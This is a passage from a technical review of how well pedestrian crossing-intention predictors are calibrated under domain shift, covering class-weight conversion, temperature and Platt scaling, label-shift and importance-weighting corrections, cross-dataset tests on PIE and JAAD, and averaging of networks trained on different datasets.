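The usual class weights are inversely proportional to each class's share, so β / (1 − β) equals (1 − p) / p. Label shift would multiply the odds by the same factor if the share of pedestrians who cross changed from p to one half. In the ideal case, the network therefore outputs the probabilities for an imaginary population in which half of the pedestrians cross. Multiplying the odds of an output by a real population's odds of crossing gives the odds, and hence the probability, for that population.

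The table below does this for the crossing shares reported by Gesnouin and colleagues. It is an original calculation, not a published result.

| Network output | Probability on PIE | On JAAD-behaviour | On JAAD-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.48 |

For example, an output of 0.80 has odds of 4. On PIE, 512 pedestrians cross and 1,330 do not, so the converted odds are 4 × 512/1,330 = 1.54, which is a probability of 0.61. On JAAD-all, the same output converts to a crossing probability slightly below 0.5.

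The calculation assumes that the network fits its weighted objective exactly, and that crossers and non-crossers each look the same in the training and test data. It also counts each pedestrian once, but networks train on short sequences. Landry and Akhloufi take 4,770 training sequences from PIE, which has only 1,842 pedestrians in total. If crossers contribute more sequences per person than non-crossers, the shares that determine the weights will differ from those in the table. With Li and Müller's slightly different JAAD counts, an output of 0.80 corresponds to 0.91 on JAAD-behaviour instead of 0.87, and to 0.46 on JAAD-all instead of 0.48.

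The conversion does not depend on the share of pedestrians who cross in the training dataset. If two datasets differed only in that share, a class-weighted predictor trained on either would give the same outputs, and the table would apply to both. Those outputs would be too high on PIE and too low on JAAD-behaviour, even in an in-domain test. So when a cross-dataset test finds miscalibration, some of it may come from the class weights. A tester can check this by converting the outputs before measuring calibration.

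Caplin and colleagues tested their formula on 112,120 chest X-rays, using networks that detect pneumonia. They trained the networks with β at 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, and only those with equal weights (β = 0.5) were calibrated. After conversion with the formula, the outputs of the other networks were calibrated too. But each X-ray's score was an average over 80 networks, and Caplin and colleagues think this averaging probably explains why the calibration was so good, since single deep networks tend to be overconfident.

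Class weights may also change what a network learns, and a formula applied to its output cannot undo that. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) finds, in a theoretical analysis, that calibration gets worse as one class becomes rarer, even after rebalancing. It is therefore best to treat the converted probabilities in the table as a starting point and check them on held-out pedestrians.

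Some developers rebalance the data instead of weighting the classes. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) compares several rebalancing methods on five tabular datasets. The conversion worked when developers had discarded cases from the common class, but not when they had used SMOTE, which generates artificial cases of the rare class. SMOTE changes the distribution of features within the rare class as well as the class's share of the data, so the first factor in Bayes' rule changes too.

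### Why a temperature may not transfer

Temperature scaling is a popular way to correct a trained network's confidence. It divides the raw score z by a single positive number, the temperature T:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

For a network with one score per class, the formula is softmax(z/T). Developers choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on validation data (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*). A temperature above 1 pulls probabilities towards 0.5. With T = 2, for example, a score of 2.2 gives 0.75 instead of 0.90, and a score of −2.9 gives 0.19 instead of 0.05. The ranking of pedestrians and every yes-or-no answer at a threshold of 0.5 stay the same.

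Temperature scaling can't correct for label shift or class weights, because a score of zero gives 0.5 whatever the temperature. In the ideal case above, for example, an output of 0.50 on PIE should become 0.28. The label-shift correction adds a constant to z, the logarithm of the odds. For the stadium street, that constant is ln 6, or about 1.8. Platt scaling replaces z with az + b, where a and b are fitted, so it can both stretch the scores and shift them. But it needs more data to fit well because it has two parameters instead of one.

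A temperature also depends on how often the network is wrong on the validation data. Suppose that among validation cases with a confidence of 0.90 (z = 2.2 or −2.2), the network is right 75% of the time. The best temperature for these cases is 2. In another city the images are less familiar, and the network is right only 60% of the time at the same scores. The best temperature there would be about 5.4, but the developer cannot learn this from the first city's data. With T = 2, the network's confidence there is still 0.75.

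Recent tests on image classifiers found this problem repeatedly. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) tested networks on objects from familiar broad classes but of subtypes missing from the training data. On one dataset, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 2.5 to 1.4 percentage points for familiar subtypes, but only from 21.7 to 17.8 for new ones. On another, the ECE for new subtypes fell much further, from 19.3 to 8.3. The gap between familiar and new subtypes remained for all five network designs on all four datasets. A more flexible method, vector scaling, did better on familiar subtypes but transferred worst to new ones, possibly because it overfitted the familiar ones.

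In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a temperature fitted on clear satellite images did not improve calibration when clouds covered part of the scene. At a middle level of cloud, one group of models had an ECE of 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. According to *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), correction after training can leave a network worse calibrated under severe shift than no correction. This could happen if a network is underconfident on its validation data, because the fitted temperature would then be below 1 and would raise confidence everywhere, including on images where the network is often wrong.

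To find a better way to calibrate under shift, Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight image tasks with real shifts, such as a different hospital scanner or a different region. Adding a few unrelated images, photographs of textures, to the validation data made single networks better calibrated on shifted data. Ordinary temperature scaling with these extra images did at least as well as a method designed for shift. On several tasks, however, calibration on the original data got worse. This trade-off is expected if the extra images just make the network less confident, because no single temperature suits both the original and the shifted data.

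### What unlabelled footage can repair

A developer can easily record video in a new city, but someone then has to label who crossed and when. Some corrections to the predicted probabilities need only the unlabelled video, provided that certain properties of the data have not changed.

Under label shift, the only unknown is q, the new share of crossers. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, recommend estimating it with a procedure by Saerens and colleagues that requires no retraining. The developer averages the predictor's outputs on the new footage to get a first estimate of q. The developer then corrects every output for that share, averages again, and repeats until the estimate stops changing.

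Suppose that outside the stadium, 80% of people who cross look at the traffic first, compared with 20% of people who don't cross. On a normal evening, a calibrated predictor using only this cue would give a crossing probability of 0.50 to people who look and 0.06 to people who don't. After a match, the share of people who look rises from 32% to 56%. The average output is then 0.31, and successive rounds of correction raise it to 0.40, 0.47 and 0.52, gradually approaching 0.60, the true share of people who cross.

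The procedure raises its estimate of the share of people who cross because more people now look like crossers. If 56% of people had looked at the road because of a siren, it would still estimate that share at 0.60, even if only one in five was about to cross. It also needs calibrated probabilities, so Alexandari and colleagues first calibrate the model on source data. For a class-weighted predictor, the developer should either undo the weights beforehand or enter 0.5 as the training share.

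Two newer methods also require each class to look the same in the new data as in the old. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) proposes another way to estimate the new class shares, and *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) estimates how badly calibrated a model is on the new data.

A developer who knows the new share from a separate street count can check whether the corrected probabilities average out to it. In Tasche's example, the true share rises from 1% to 5%, but the distribution of scores changes in a way that label shift can't produce. The corrected probabilities average 6% instead of 5%, which shows that something is wrong. Matching the overall share doesn't prove a correction right, however, because Tasche also shows that several other corrections reach exactly 5% while giving individual cases quite different probabilities.

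For covariate shift, the standard method is importance weighting. It reuses the labelled data from the training city, but gives each case a weight equal to how much more common its input is in the new city. In the example with the score of 0.4, marked crossings go from 50% to 10% of the group, so those cases get a weight of 0.2, and unmarked places get 1.8. The weighted share of crossers is

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.20 = 0.24

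which is the right answer for the second city, obtained without any labels from it. Afrin and Shihab prove that with exact weights this works for any loss, so a developer can fit a temperature or a Platt correction as if the labels came from the new city.

In practice, the weights have to be estimated, usually by training a second classifier to tell the two cities' footage apart. The method fails if the classifier does this too well, because then the training city contains no cases that resemble the new one. When Afrin and Shihab tried this on real text tasks, their classifier typically separated the tasks perfectly, the weights came out nearly equal, and the weighted correction was no better than the unweighted one.

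Pedestrian datasets probably have the same problem, since a classifier could tell PIE from most other footage by its wide-angle lens alone. A developer could instead base the weights on a few features that both cities share, such as road markings, distance from the kerb and the size of the person in the image. The correction is then valid only if those features capture every difference that affects crossing.

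Afrin and Shihab also tested the corrections on real scores from 12 language models acting as graders, altering the data so that only one thing changed at a time. The table gives the average Brier score on the new data, where lower is better. The estimated correction is the procedure of Saerens and colleagues in the label-shift row and importance weighting in the other rows. The ideal correction uses the true weights or class shares, which nobody would know in practice.

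| What changed | Platt scaling fitted on source data | With estimated correction | With ideal correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs only, strong shift | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Inputs only, mild shift | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Class shares only | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| Outcomes for the same score | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |

The strong shift was designed to make weighting necessary, so the large improvement in the first row shows that the method can work, but not that it usually does. In the last row, even the ideal weights made no difference.

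### Changed behaviour needs new labels

Unlabelled footage can't show whether people in the new city behave differently in the same situation. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two imaginary populations that produce identical inputs. Applied to crossing, 25% of pedestrians cross in one city and 75% in the other, but the videos up to the moment of prediction look the same. Any method that uses only the videos must give the same probability in both cities. The safest choice is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.25 in each city, and any other choice has a larger error in one of them.

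Bokkasam and colleagues describe scenes where a car yields to a hesitating pedestrian in Toronto but not in India, which suggests that this difficulty is real. A developer who moves a predictor between such places has to observe how people in the new place respond to traffic.

Calibration error, averaged over all cases, is at least as large as the difference between the average predicted probability and the share of pedestrians who cross. If the predictions average 0.30 and 15% of people cross, the error is at least 0.15, so a simple count of crossers can give a first warning of miscalibration. The error can also be large when the average prediction equals the share who cross. Suppose a predictor gives half of the pedestrians a probability of 0.25 and the other half 0.75, but in the new city 75% of the first group cross and 25% of the second. The average prediction and the share of crossers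 are both 0.50, yet every prediction is wrong by 0.50.

Labels from the new city are more useful for fitting a correction. Afrin and Shihab compared correction methods on 448 transfers, each moving one of eight graders from one type of task to another. The table shows the average change in Brier score compared with no correction, and how often the correction made the score worse.

| Correction | Change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
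|---|---|---|
| Temperature from 16 target labels | −0.171 | 9% |
| Temperature from several other domains | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature from one source domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling from 16 target labels | −0.136 | 12% |
| Platt scaling from one source domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling from one source domain, then the procedure of Saerens and colleagues | +0.023 | 49% |

The procedure that worked under pure label shift was harmful on average here, so applying it without evidence of label shift is risky. The top few methods are too close to rank because their confidence intervals overlap widely. These graders were extremely overconfident, with an ECE of 0.39 before correction, so almost any temperature above 1 would have helped. For four newer graders with better initial probabilities, Platt scaling fitted on a source domain made the Brier score slightly worse on average,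 but fitting it on 16 target labels still improved the score.

Sixteen labels would be less useful for pedestrians. They would have to come from 16 different people, not 16 overlapping clips, and at JAAD-all's crossing share only about three of those people would cross. That might be enough to fit one temperature, but it would be far too little to check whether people given a 5% chance of crossing do so 5% of the time.

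A developer with no labels from the new city can use labels from several others. The simplest method pools validation data from all of them and fits a single temperature, as in the second row of the table. More complex methods, some listed in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), learn to predict a suitable temperature for each input. Roschewitz and colleagues consider one such approach highly impractical because it needs several domains at validation time, and those domains have to resemble the shift that occurs later.

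For a crossing predictor trained on PIE, this could mean fitting the temperature on JAAD and then testing on the Indian footage. The network should not have been trained on the validation datasets, since the aim is to measure how overconfident it is in unfamiliar places. Few pedestrian datasets are available, so a developer would have to guess the temperature for a new city from only a handful of domains.

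## Experiments that train on one pedestrian dataset and test on another

The most direct way to study domain shift is to train a crossing predictor on one dataset and test it on another. Researchers do this much less often than in-domain testing, and they mostly score the yes-or-no answers instead of the probabilities. In these tests, predictors perform much worse on unfamiliar footage. The experiments provide far less evidence about calibration, although a few published precision figures indirectly show miscalibration.

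### What each test holds out

A good test score shows only that a predictor can handle whatever the tester held out of its training data, and common experimental designs hold out very different things.

| Test design | Training data | What is new in the test |
|---|---|---|
| In-domain | Part of dataset A | Other pedestrians from A |
| Swapped training set | Dataset B | The pedestrians, streets and cameras of A |
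| Leave one dataset out | Every available dataset except A | The pedestrians, streets and cameras of A |
| Joint training | Parts of A and B together | Other pedestrians from A and B |
| Synthetic to real | Simulated video, sometimes with part of A | Real streets and people, if all the training video was simulated |
| Zero-shot | None chosen by the tester | Unknown, because the model's earlier training may have included A |

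In-domain tests on JAAD and PIE hold out whole videos but not places or equipment. *Multi-Context Fusion Transformer for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction in Urban Environments* (Li, Zhong and Müller, 2025) uses the standard PIE split, which assigns three of the six recording sets to training, two to validation and one to testing. All six were recorded in downtown Toronto.

Training on all datasets but one and testing on the one left out is closest to the situation of a developer entering a new city, who would train on everything available. With only JAAD and PIE, this is the same as training on one and testing on the other. Adding a third source, such as the Indian footage in IDD-PeD, makes it a separate test, which could show whether more varied training data helps in a place that contributed none.

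Joint training on both datasets leaves no unseen domain for testing. The network could learn to recognise PIE's wide-angle lens and apply different rules to each dataset. It would then score well on both and still fail in a third city.

### Swapping the training set

Gesnouin and colleagues appear to have been the first to systematically train crossing predictors on one dataset and test them on another. Of their eleven models, two use only the last frame, three are general video networks, and six combine inputs such as body pose and position in the image. For each test set, they changed only the training data, keeping the split, the 16-frame window and the training routine the same.

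Models performed worse without the vehicle's speed, which only PIE measures. When Landry and Akhloufi removed speed from TrajFusionNet+, its in-domain AUC on PIE fell from 0.91 to 0.86, and the accuracy of Li and colleagues' model fell from 90% to 83%. Speed is probably useful partly because human drivers slow down when they see someone about to step out, so it reflects the driver's own prediction. In an automated vehicle, speed depends on the planner, which depends on the predictor, so a test without speed may be more realistic.

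All eleven models did worse when trained on PIE and tested on JAAD, or the other way round. Gesnouin and colleagues chart the size of the drop and conclude that no model generalised satisfactorily. The models showed hardly any sign of generalising even when trained on PIE, which the researchers consider the more varied dataset, and tested on the small JAAD-behaviour set.

Some models did worse than random guessing in proportion to the class shares. On PIE, guessing this way means predicting "will cross" 28% of the time, which gives an F1 of 0.28 and an AUC of 0.5. A model can fall below this level by giving lower scores to pedestrians who cross than to those who don't. It can also rank pedestrians reasonably well but predict "will not cross" too often for the new dataset, which lowers F1. Adjusting the probabilities could fix the second problem, but the usual corrections would not fix a wrong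 ranking.

Gesnouin and colleagues ranked the models across the different training and test sets and checked whether the differences between them could be due to chance. No model was clearly best. The general video networks C3D and I3D did about as well as networks designed for crossing prediction, although the specialised networks usually do better when trained and tested on the same dataset.

The ranking test may have been too weak to find a winner, however. Three training sets and three test sets give nine combinations. If each contributed one score, a model that beat another in all nine would get a p-value of about 0.004 in the Wilcoxon test used to compare pairs. Eleven models form 55 pairs, so at the significance level of 0.1, the correction for multiple comparisons requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.1/55, or about 0.0018, which no pair could have reached. The lack of a winner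 is a good reason to distrust small differences between published models, but it doesn't show that the models are equally good.

Models trained on JAAD-all did well on JAAD-behaviour, a much easier swap than the others, because JAAD-all contains the JAAD-behaviour pedestrians plus the bystanders. The test pedestrians were still new, but the training data included others from the same video collection. The reverse swap failed because JAAD-behaviour does not include the distant bystanders.

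When Li and colleagues gave their model only the coordinates of the pedestrian's bounding box, its in-domain AUC was 0.85 on JAAD-all but 0.48 on JAAD-behaviour. Position in the image is evidently enough to identify many of the bystanders, but it doesn't help predict which people near the road will cross. A model trained on JAAD-all can therefore score well using a cue that depends heavily on where the camera points.

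An easy transfer for yes-or-no answers may still be a hard one for calibration, because the two versions have such different crossing shares.

Two of the six possible pairings of training and test sets stay within JAAD, so the study's evidence about unfamiliar streets comes from the four pairings between JAAD and PIE. One of these two video collections covers only one city, and only in daylight.

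### Pre-training on sports video

Gesnouin and colleagues noticed that general networks such as C3D and I3D seemed to benefit from pre-training (training on a large, unrelated dataset before the crossing data). To isolate the effect, they trained I3D five times from random weights and five times from weights learned on Sports-1M, a large set of sports videos. The table shows the average results on each dataset.

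| Dataset | AUC, random weights | AUC, pre-trained | ECE, random weights | ECE, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.205 ± 0.062 | 0.026 ± 0.007 |
| JAAD-behaviour | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.184 ± 0.089 | 0.143 ± 0.020 |
| JAAD-all | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.111 ± 0.069 | 0.054 ± 0.010 |

They conclude that pre-training significantly improves calibration on all three datasets. The improvement is very large on PIE but less certain on the other two. If the ± figures are standard deviations over the five runs, the difference in ECE is more than six standard errors on PIE, slightly under two on JAAD-all and only one on JAAD-behaviour. These standard errors don't include the uncertainty from having few test pedestrians.

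The random-weight network had also learned very little on two of the datasets, with an AUC of 0.50 on JAAD-behaviour and 0.55 on PIE. Its ECE was about 0.2 on both, so its confidence was either far too high or far too low. Part of the effect of pre-training was to turn a network that barely worked into one that worked moderately well, at least on PIE.

All these figures come from in-domain tests, so they don't measure how pre-training affects calibration under domain shift. Pre-training could plausibly help there, because a network that has already learned to recognise human movement may rely less on the peculiarities of Toronto streets. But even without a domain shift, the pre-trained network's ECE was more than five times as high on JAAD-behaviour as on PIE, so pre-training doesn't guarantee good calibration. To measure its effect under shift, a tester would have to train both versions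 on PIE and compute their ECE on JAAD. The closest figures in the study are averages of three networks, one trained on each dataset.

### Higher scores on the same datasets

In-domain scores have kept rising since 2022. Among the twenty models that Li and colleagues list, including their own, the best accuracy is 94% on PIE, 93% on JAAD-all and 74% on JAAD-behaviour. Always answering "will cross" would be right about 62% of the time on JAAD-behaviour, so the progress there is modest.

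Li and colleagues' own model has the highest accuracy on both versions of JAAD. Its inputs are human annotations, such as whether the pedestrian is looking at the car or making a hand gesture, which a vehicle would have to estimate from video. They argue that such explicit attributes should generalise better than raw images. This is reasonable, because "looking at the car" means the same thing whatever lens the camera has. But they trained and tested separately on each dataset, so their results don't show whether the attributes do generalise better.

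Small differences between published scores mean little, because papers list different scores for the same model. For the benchmark's PCPA model on PIE, Li and colleagues list an AUC of 0.85, Bokkasam and colleagues 0.86 and Landry and Akhloufi 0.91. This range is wider than many of the improvements reported for new models.

Results on IDD-PeD are another reason to be cautious about rankings. Bokkasam and colleagues tested eight models on their Indian footage, and only PCPA had an AUC above 0.61. The best F1 was 0.33, compared with 0.80 on PIE and 0.65 on JAAD. MaskPCPA, a successor to PCPA that adds a map of the whole scene, had the highest AUC of the eight on JAAD and tied for the highest on PIE, but on IDD-PeD it was ten points behind PCPA.

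Bokkasam and colleagues suggest that PCPA did better because it is larger, with 31 million parameters against 3 million for MaskPCPA. This explanation is doubtful, since Li and colleagues count 61 million parameters for MaskPCPA, perhaps because they include the network that processes the images.

On the Indian dataset, PCPA's AUC was 0.74 by day and 0.65 by night, and I3D's fell from 0.65 to 0.51, close to chance. The dataset contains both day and night footage, so training presumably included night scenes. A predictor trained only on PIE's daytime footage would probably do even worse at night. These scores appear to be in-domain, so measuring how performance changes from Toronto to India would require running PIE-trained models on the Indian test videos.

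### One network for two datasets

Landry and Akhloufi trained TrajFusionNet+ and five other models on PIE and JAAD-all together, then tested each model on the two datasets separately. They argue this is more realistic than training a new network for every dataset, because manufacturers don't normally retrain a vehicle's software for each street it drives on. Joint training tests whether one set of weights can serve two domains, but the network has already seen both domains in training.

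Scores fell well below the usual in-domain results, even though the network had more training data. Landry and Akhloufi attribute part of the drop to the missing speed input and suspect that overfitting caused the rest. Their tests of TrajFusionNet+ without speed can be used to separate the two effects.

| Training of TrajFusionNet+ | PIE AUC | PIE recall | JAAD-all AUC | JAAD-all recall | JAAD-all accuracy |
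|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On each dataset alone, with speed | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| On each dataset alone, without speed | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| On both together, without speed | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.89 |

On PIE, most of the fall in AUC came from removing speed. On JAAD-all, removing speed did not change AUC, and joint training caused the whole fall of 0.08. The jointly trained network missed 38% of the crossing cases in JAAD-all, compared with 16% for the network trained on JAAD-all alone, yet its accuracy was a point higher. Non-crossers are so common in JAAD-all that a network can miss many more crossings and still be more accurate overall if it raises fewer false alarms.

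The AUC figures in the joint-training results seem to come from the yes-or-no answers instead of the predicted probabilities. For the jointly trained TrajFusionNet+ on PIE, the published accuracy, precision and recall imply that it classified about 93% of the non-crossing cases and 74% of the crossing cases correctly. The average of these is 0.84, which matches the reported AUC. The same calculation reproduces the AUC of the other models on both datasets. Rounding each probability to 0 or 1 before computing AUC gives this result, and it treats a predicted crossing probability of 0.51 the same as one of 0.99.

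The PIE scores for the older TrajFusionNet also look unreliable, because all five are identical to PCPA's. TrajFusionNet's reported precision is 0.64 on PIE, 0.66 on JAAD-all and 0.69 on the two combined, which is impossible because the combined figure must lie between the other two. The PIE scores may be a copying error, so it is unclear how much TrajFusionNet+ improves on its predecessor on PIE.

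Precision, the share of "will cross" predictions that are correct, can still provide a rough calibration check. With the usual threshold of 0.5, every pedestrian predicted to cross has a predicted probability of at least 0.5, so precision below 0.5 means that the model overestimated the crossing rate in that group. On JAAD-all, three of the jointly trained models had precision of 0.33, 0.35 and 0.41, so they overestimated the rate by at least 17, 15 and 9 percentage points. Class weights probably cause some of this overestimation, and precision on JAAD-all is sometimes below 0.5 even in-domain.

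After joint training, MaskPCPA predicted "will cross" for practically every case in JAAD-all, although only 20% of the cases were crossings. Its average predicted probability must therefore have been at least 0.5, which puts its ECE at 0.30 or higher if the tester bins by crossing probability. Landry and Akhloufi report an in-domain accuracy of 83% for the same model on JAAD-all.

### Simulated streets and general-purpose models

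Simulation offers unlimited footage of weather, lighting and near-collisions that would be hard or dangerous to film. For *Gating Syn-to-Real Knowledge for Pedestrian Crossing Prediction in Safe Driving*, Bai, Fang and colleagues created 3,181 video sequences in the driving simulator CARLA, each with one pedestrian. CARLA has no model of pedestrian behaviour, so they placed the pedestrians and chose their destinations by hand. The pedestrian crosses in 39% of the sequences, but this figure is not evidence of how often pedestrians cross on real streets.

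A network trained only on these simulated sequences did worse on PIE than one trained on PIE itself. Adding the simulated video to the real training data without adapting it lowered precision and F1. The full method of Bai and colleagues, which adapts the simulated data before combining it with PIE, reached an accuracy of 92% and an AUC of 0.90. This result comes from an in-domain test with extra training data, because the network also trained on PIE.

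The method's three parts were not equally useful. Training on real data alone gave an F1 of 0.74. Transferring what a network had learned from the movement of simulated bounding boxes raised it to 0.80, while transferring only the visual style of the simulated images lowered it to 0.62. Movement therefore seems to carry over from simulation to reality better than appearance, at least for this network.

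Bai and colleagues also tested their network on 50 clips from a crash dataset in which the car hits the pedestrian, along with 100 non-crossing pedestrians from the same dataset. They used all 50 crash clips for testing, so this is much closer to a true cross-dataset test. Accuracy ranged from 53% to 63% depending on how far ahead the network had to predict. Over all prediction times it was 66%, compared with 67% for always answering "will not cross".

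The crash clips differ from the benchmark in more than the streets they show. In 86% of them the pedestrian appears suddenly, so the usual half-second of video from before the crossing is missing. Bai and colleagues shortened the prediction time, and in some clips the pedestrian is already crossing during the observation. The poor scores reflect a new dataset, a changed task and unusually difficult cases. They still matter because a planner must not miss these pedestrians.

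A more recent approach does not train on crossing data. In *Seeing Beyond Frames*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) gave short JAAD-behaviour clips to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model that accepts video and text, and asked it to predict whether the marked pedestrian would be crossing 30 frames after the clip. The model was right 73% of the time when they described the car's motion in words such as "decelerating", and 64% of the time when they did not.

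Zambare and colleagues present Gemini's result as better than those of models trained on JAAD, the best of which reached 70% in their comparison. But the test sets may not be the same. Gemini's accuracy, precision and recall can all be correct only if about 80% of its test cases were crossings, whereas the figures for most of the trained models imply 62% to 67%. Always answering "crossing" would therefore have been right about 80% of the time on Gemini's test set, more often than Gemini was. When Gemini answered "crossing", it was right 96% of the time, but it missed 31% of the people who crossed.

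The test can't measure calibration because the prompt asked for a single word, "crossing" or "not-crossing". Zambare and colleagues ran every case five times, but with settings that made the answers as repeatable as possible, so the share of "crossing" answers isn't a usable probability either. A tester could instead ask the model for a number between 0 and 1 and score it as they would any other predictor's output.

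Gemini may also have trained on JAAD, whose clips have been public for years. If its training data included whole clips, it might have learned how those scenes end. Zambare and colleagues report no check for this. Testing on private or newly recorded footage would avoid the problem.

### Where calibration was measured

The table lists the calibration measures in these studies and how likely it is that a pre-trained part of the model had been trained on the test videos. The last column is inferred from the training data and publication dates.

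| Study | Calibration measure | Earlier exposure to the test videos |
|---|---|---|
| Gesnouin and colleagues | ECE and MCE, in-domain and for averaged models | Very unlikely for I3D: Sports-1M is older than JAAD and PIE |
| Li and colleagues | None | Very unlikely: the model takes annotated attributes, not video |
| Bokkasam and colleagues | None | Very unlikely: the models are older than the Indian dataset |
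| Landry and Akhloufi | None | Unlikely: the ready-made part only labels regions of an image, such as road and pavement |
| Bai and colleagues | None | Very unlikely: the main video network had no pre-training |
| Zambare and colleagues | None | Possible |

None of these studies tabulates the ECE of a single network trained on one dataset and tested on another. Measuring it requires no new footage. A researcher could run a predictor trained on PIE on the JAAD test videos, save the crossing probabilities before rounding them, and publish them with the outcomes and an identifier for each pedestrian. Other researchers could then compute any calibration measure, correct for the difference between the datasets in the share of pedestrians who cross, and resample by pedestrian to see how much of the error might be due to chance.

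## Averaging models trained on different datasets

Gesnouin and colleagues measured calibration beyond the usual in-domain test, but only for dataset ensembles, each an average of three networks trained on different datasets. An ensemble's calibration depends on how well each network performs on unfamiliar streets and on how averaging changes the probabilities, which it can do even on familiar streets. The published figures combine these two effects.

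### From three networks to one prediction

To build a dataset ensemble, the tester takes one network design and trains a separate copy on each dataset, here PIE, JAAD-behaviour and JAAD-all. All three copies then receive the same test clip, and the ensemble's crossing probability is the plain average of their outputs:

p = (p_PIE + p_behaviour + p_all) / 3

If the networks give 0.20, 0.65 and 0.50, the ensemble gives 0.45, which counts as "will not cross". The tester averages the outputs for every clip in a test set and computes AUC and ECE from these averages, using the same three networks for all three test sets.

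A deep ensemble also averages several networks, but they all train on the same data. They differ only because each starts from different random weights and trains on the examples in a different random order. A deep ensemble typically has five to ten members (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023, *Beyond Deep Ensembles*). Its members tend to disagree where the training data doesn't determine the answer. In a dataset ensemble, members can also disagree because they trained on different streets, cameras or pedestrians. For example, JAAD-all contains far more distant bystanders than JAAD-behaviour.

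Developers normally use deep ensembles to improve predictions, but Gesnouin and colleagues used the dataset ensemble as a test. They call it the closest plausible approximation of a model's robustness in real use because it combines all the available conditions and training examples and removes each dataset's sampling bias.

The first half of this argument is reasonable, since a manufacturer would use all the footage it had. The second half is overstated, because averaging dilutes the bias of each dataset but doesn't remove it. JAAD also has twice as much influence as PIE, since two of the three networks were trained on the same JAAD videos.

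A manufacturer with access to all the footage could also train a single network on everything, as Landry and Akhloufi did with PIE and JAAD-all. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) explains that, in statistical theory, combining the information itself is better than combining forecasts. The paper quotes earlier work that lists company confidentiality among the reasons this is often impossible. Two manufacturers that refuse to share street footage might still agree to share their networks' outputs, which would make a dataset ensemble practical.

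### Equal AUC, unequal calibration

Gesnouin and colleagues built a dataset ensemble from each of their eleven models. The table shows pairs that rank pedestrians about equally well on the same test set.

| Test set | Model | AUC | ECE | MCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAAD-all | C3D | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| JAAD-all | SPI-net | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| JAAD-all | I3D | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| JAAD-all | VGG16 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
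| PIE | ResNet50 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| PIE | C3D | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.43 |

SPI-net, which works from body pose and position, has an ECE about seven times that of C3D, a general video network. The reported margins on these ECE values are 0.01 to 0.02, so run-to-run variation is unlikely to explain the difference. SPI-net has the higher F1, at 0.50 against 0.43, so a developer who looked only at classification scores would choose it.

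The C3D ensemble has the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of the eleven ensembles on JAAD-all but the highest on PIE, although it consists of the same three networks in both tests.

These ECE values use the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, so they don't show whether SPI-net's ensemble was overconfident or underconfident. Seligmann and colleagues suggest also reporting ECE without the absolute value, which makes overconfidence negative and underconfidence positive. In their experiments, most models erred in the same direction on nearly all predictions, so the signed ECE lost little information.

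### Six versions of one network

Gesnouin and colleagues then asked whether methods designed to improve a network's uncertainty estimates would help. They tested six versions of I3D, training each five times.

The first two versions output an ordinary softmax probability. One started from random weights and the other from weights learned on sports video, which made it much better calibrated in-domain. The remaining four add something to the pre-trained version, and one of these adds only temperature scaling.

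Monte Carlo dropout builds on dropout, a training technique that switches off a random share of the network's units at each step so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs each clip through the network several times, and averages the slightly different outputs. Last-layer dropout does this only for the units that feed the final layer, which takes less computation because the rest of the network runs only once per clip.

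Last-layer variational inference replaces each fixed weight in the final layer with a normal distribution, whose mean and spread are learned in training. To make a prediction, the network draws a set of weights at random from these distributions, computes the output, repeats this several times and averages the results. Gesnouin and colleagues changed only the final layer to keep the pre-trained weights in the others.

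The table gives the mean ECE over the three test sets, first for single networks trained and tested on the same dataset and then for dataset ensembles.

| Version of I3D | In-domain | Dataset ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.166 | 0.096 |
| Pre-trained | 0.074 | 0.077 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.056 | 0.078 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.042 | 0.085 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.079 | 0.077 |
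| Last-layer variational inference | 0.070 | 0.042 |

Temperature scaling drops from first to fifth, while last-layer variational inference rises from third to first. Gesnouin and colleagues conclude that most methods fail to generalise under dataset shift and that last-layer variational inference is a promising exception. They also report that good in-domain calibration is not associated with good calibration of the ensemble. Six versions are too few to establish this, since the correlation between the two columns changes from about 0.4 to about −0.4 when the random-weight version is left out.

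Three of the six means rise and three fall, so they don't show a general decline in calibration. For the pre-trained version and last-layer dropout, the change is at most 0.003. The results for each test set are more informative. The next table shows how many of the six versions did better as a dataset ensemble than as a single in-domain network.

| Test set | Lower ECE | Higher AUC |
|---|---|---|
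| PIE | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| JAAD-behaviour | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| JAAD-all | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

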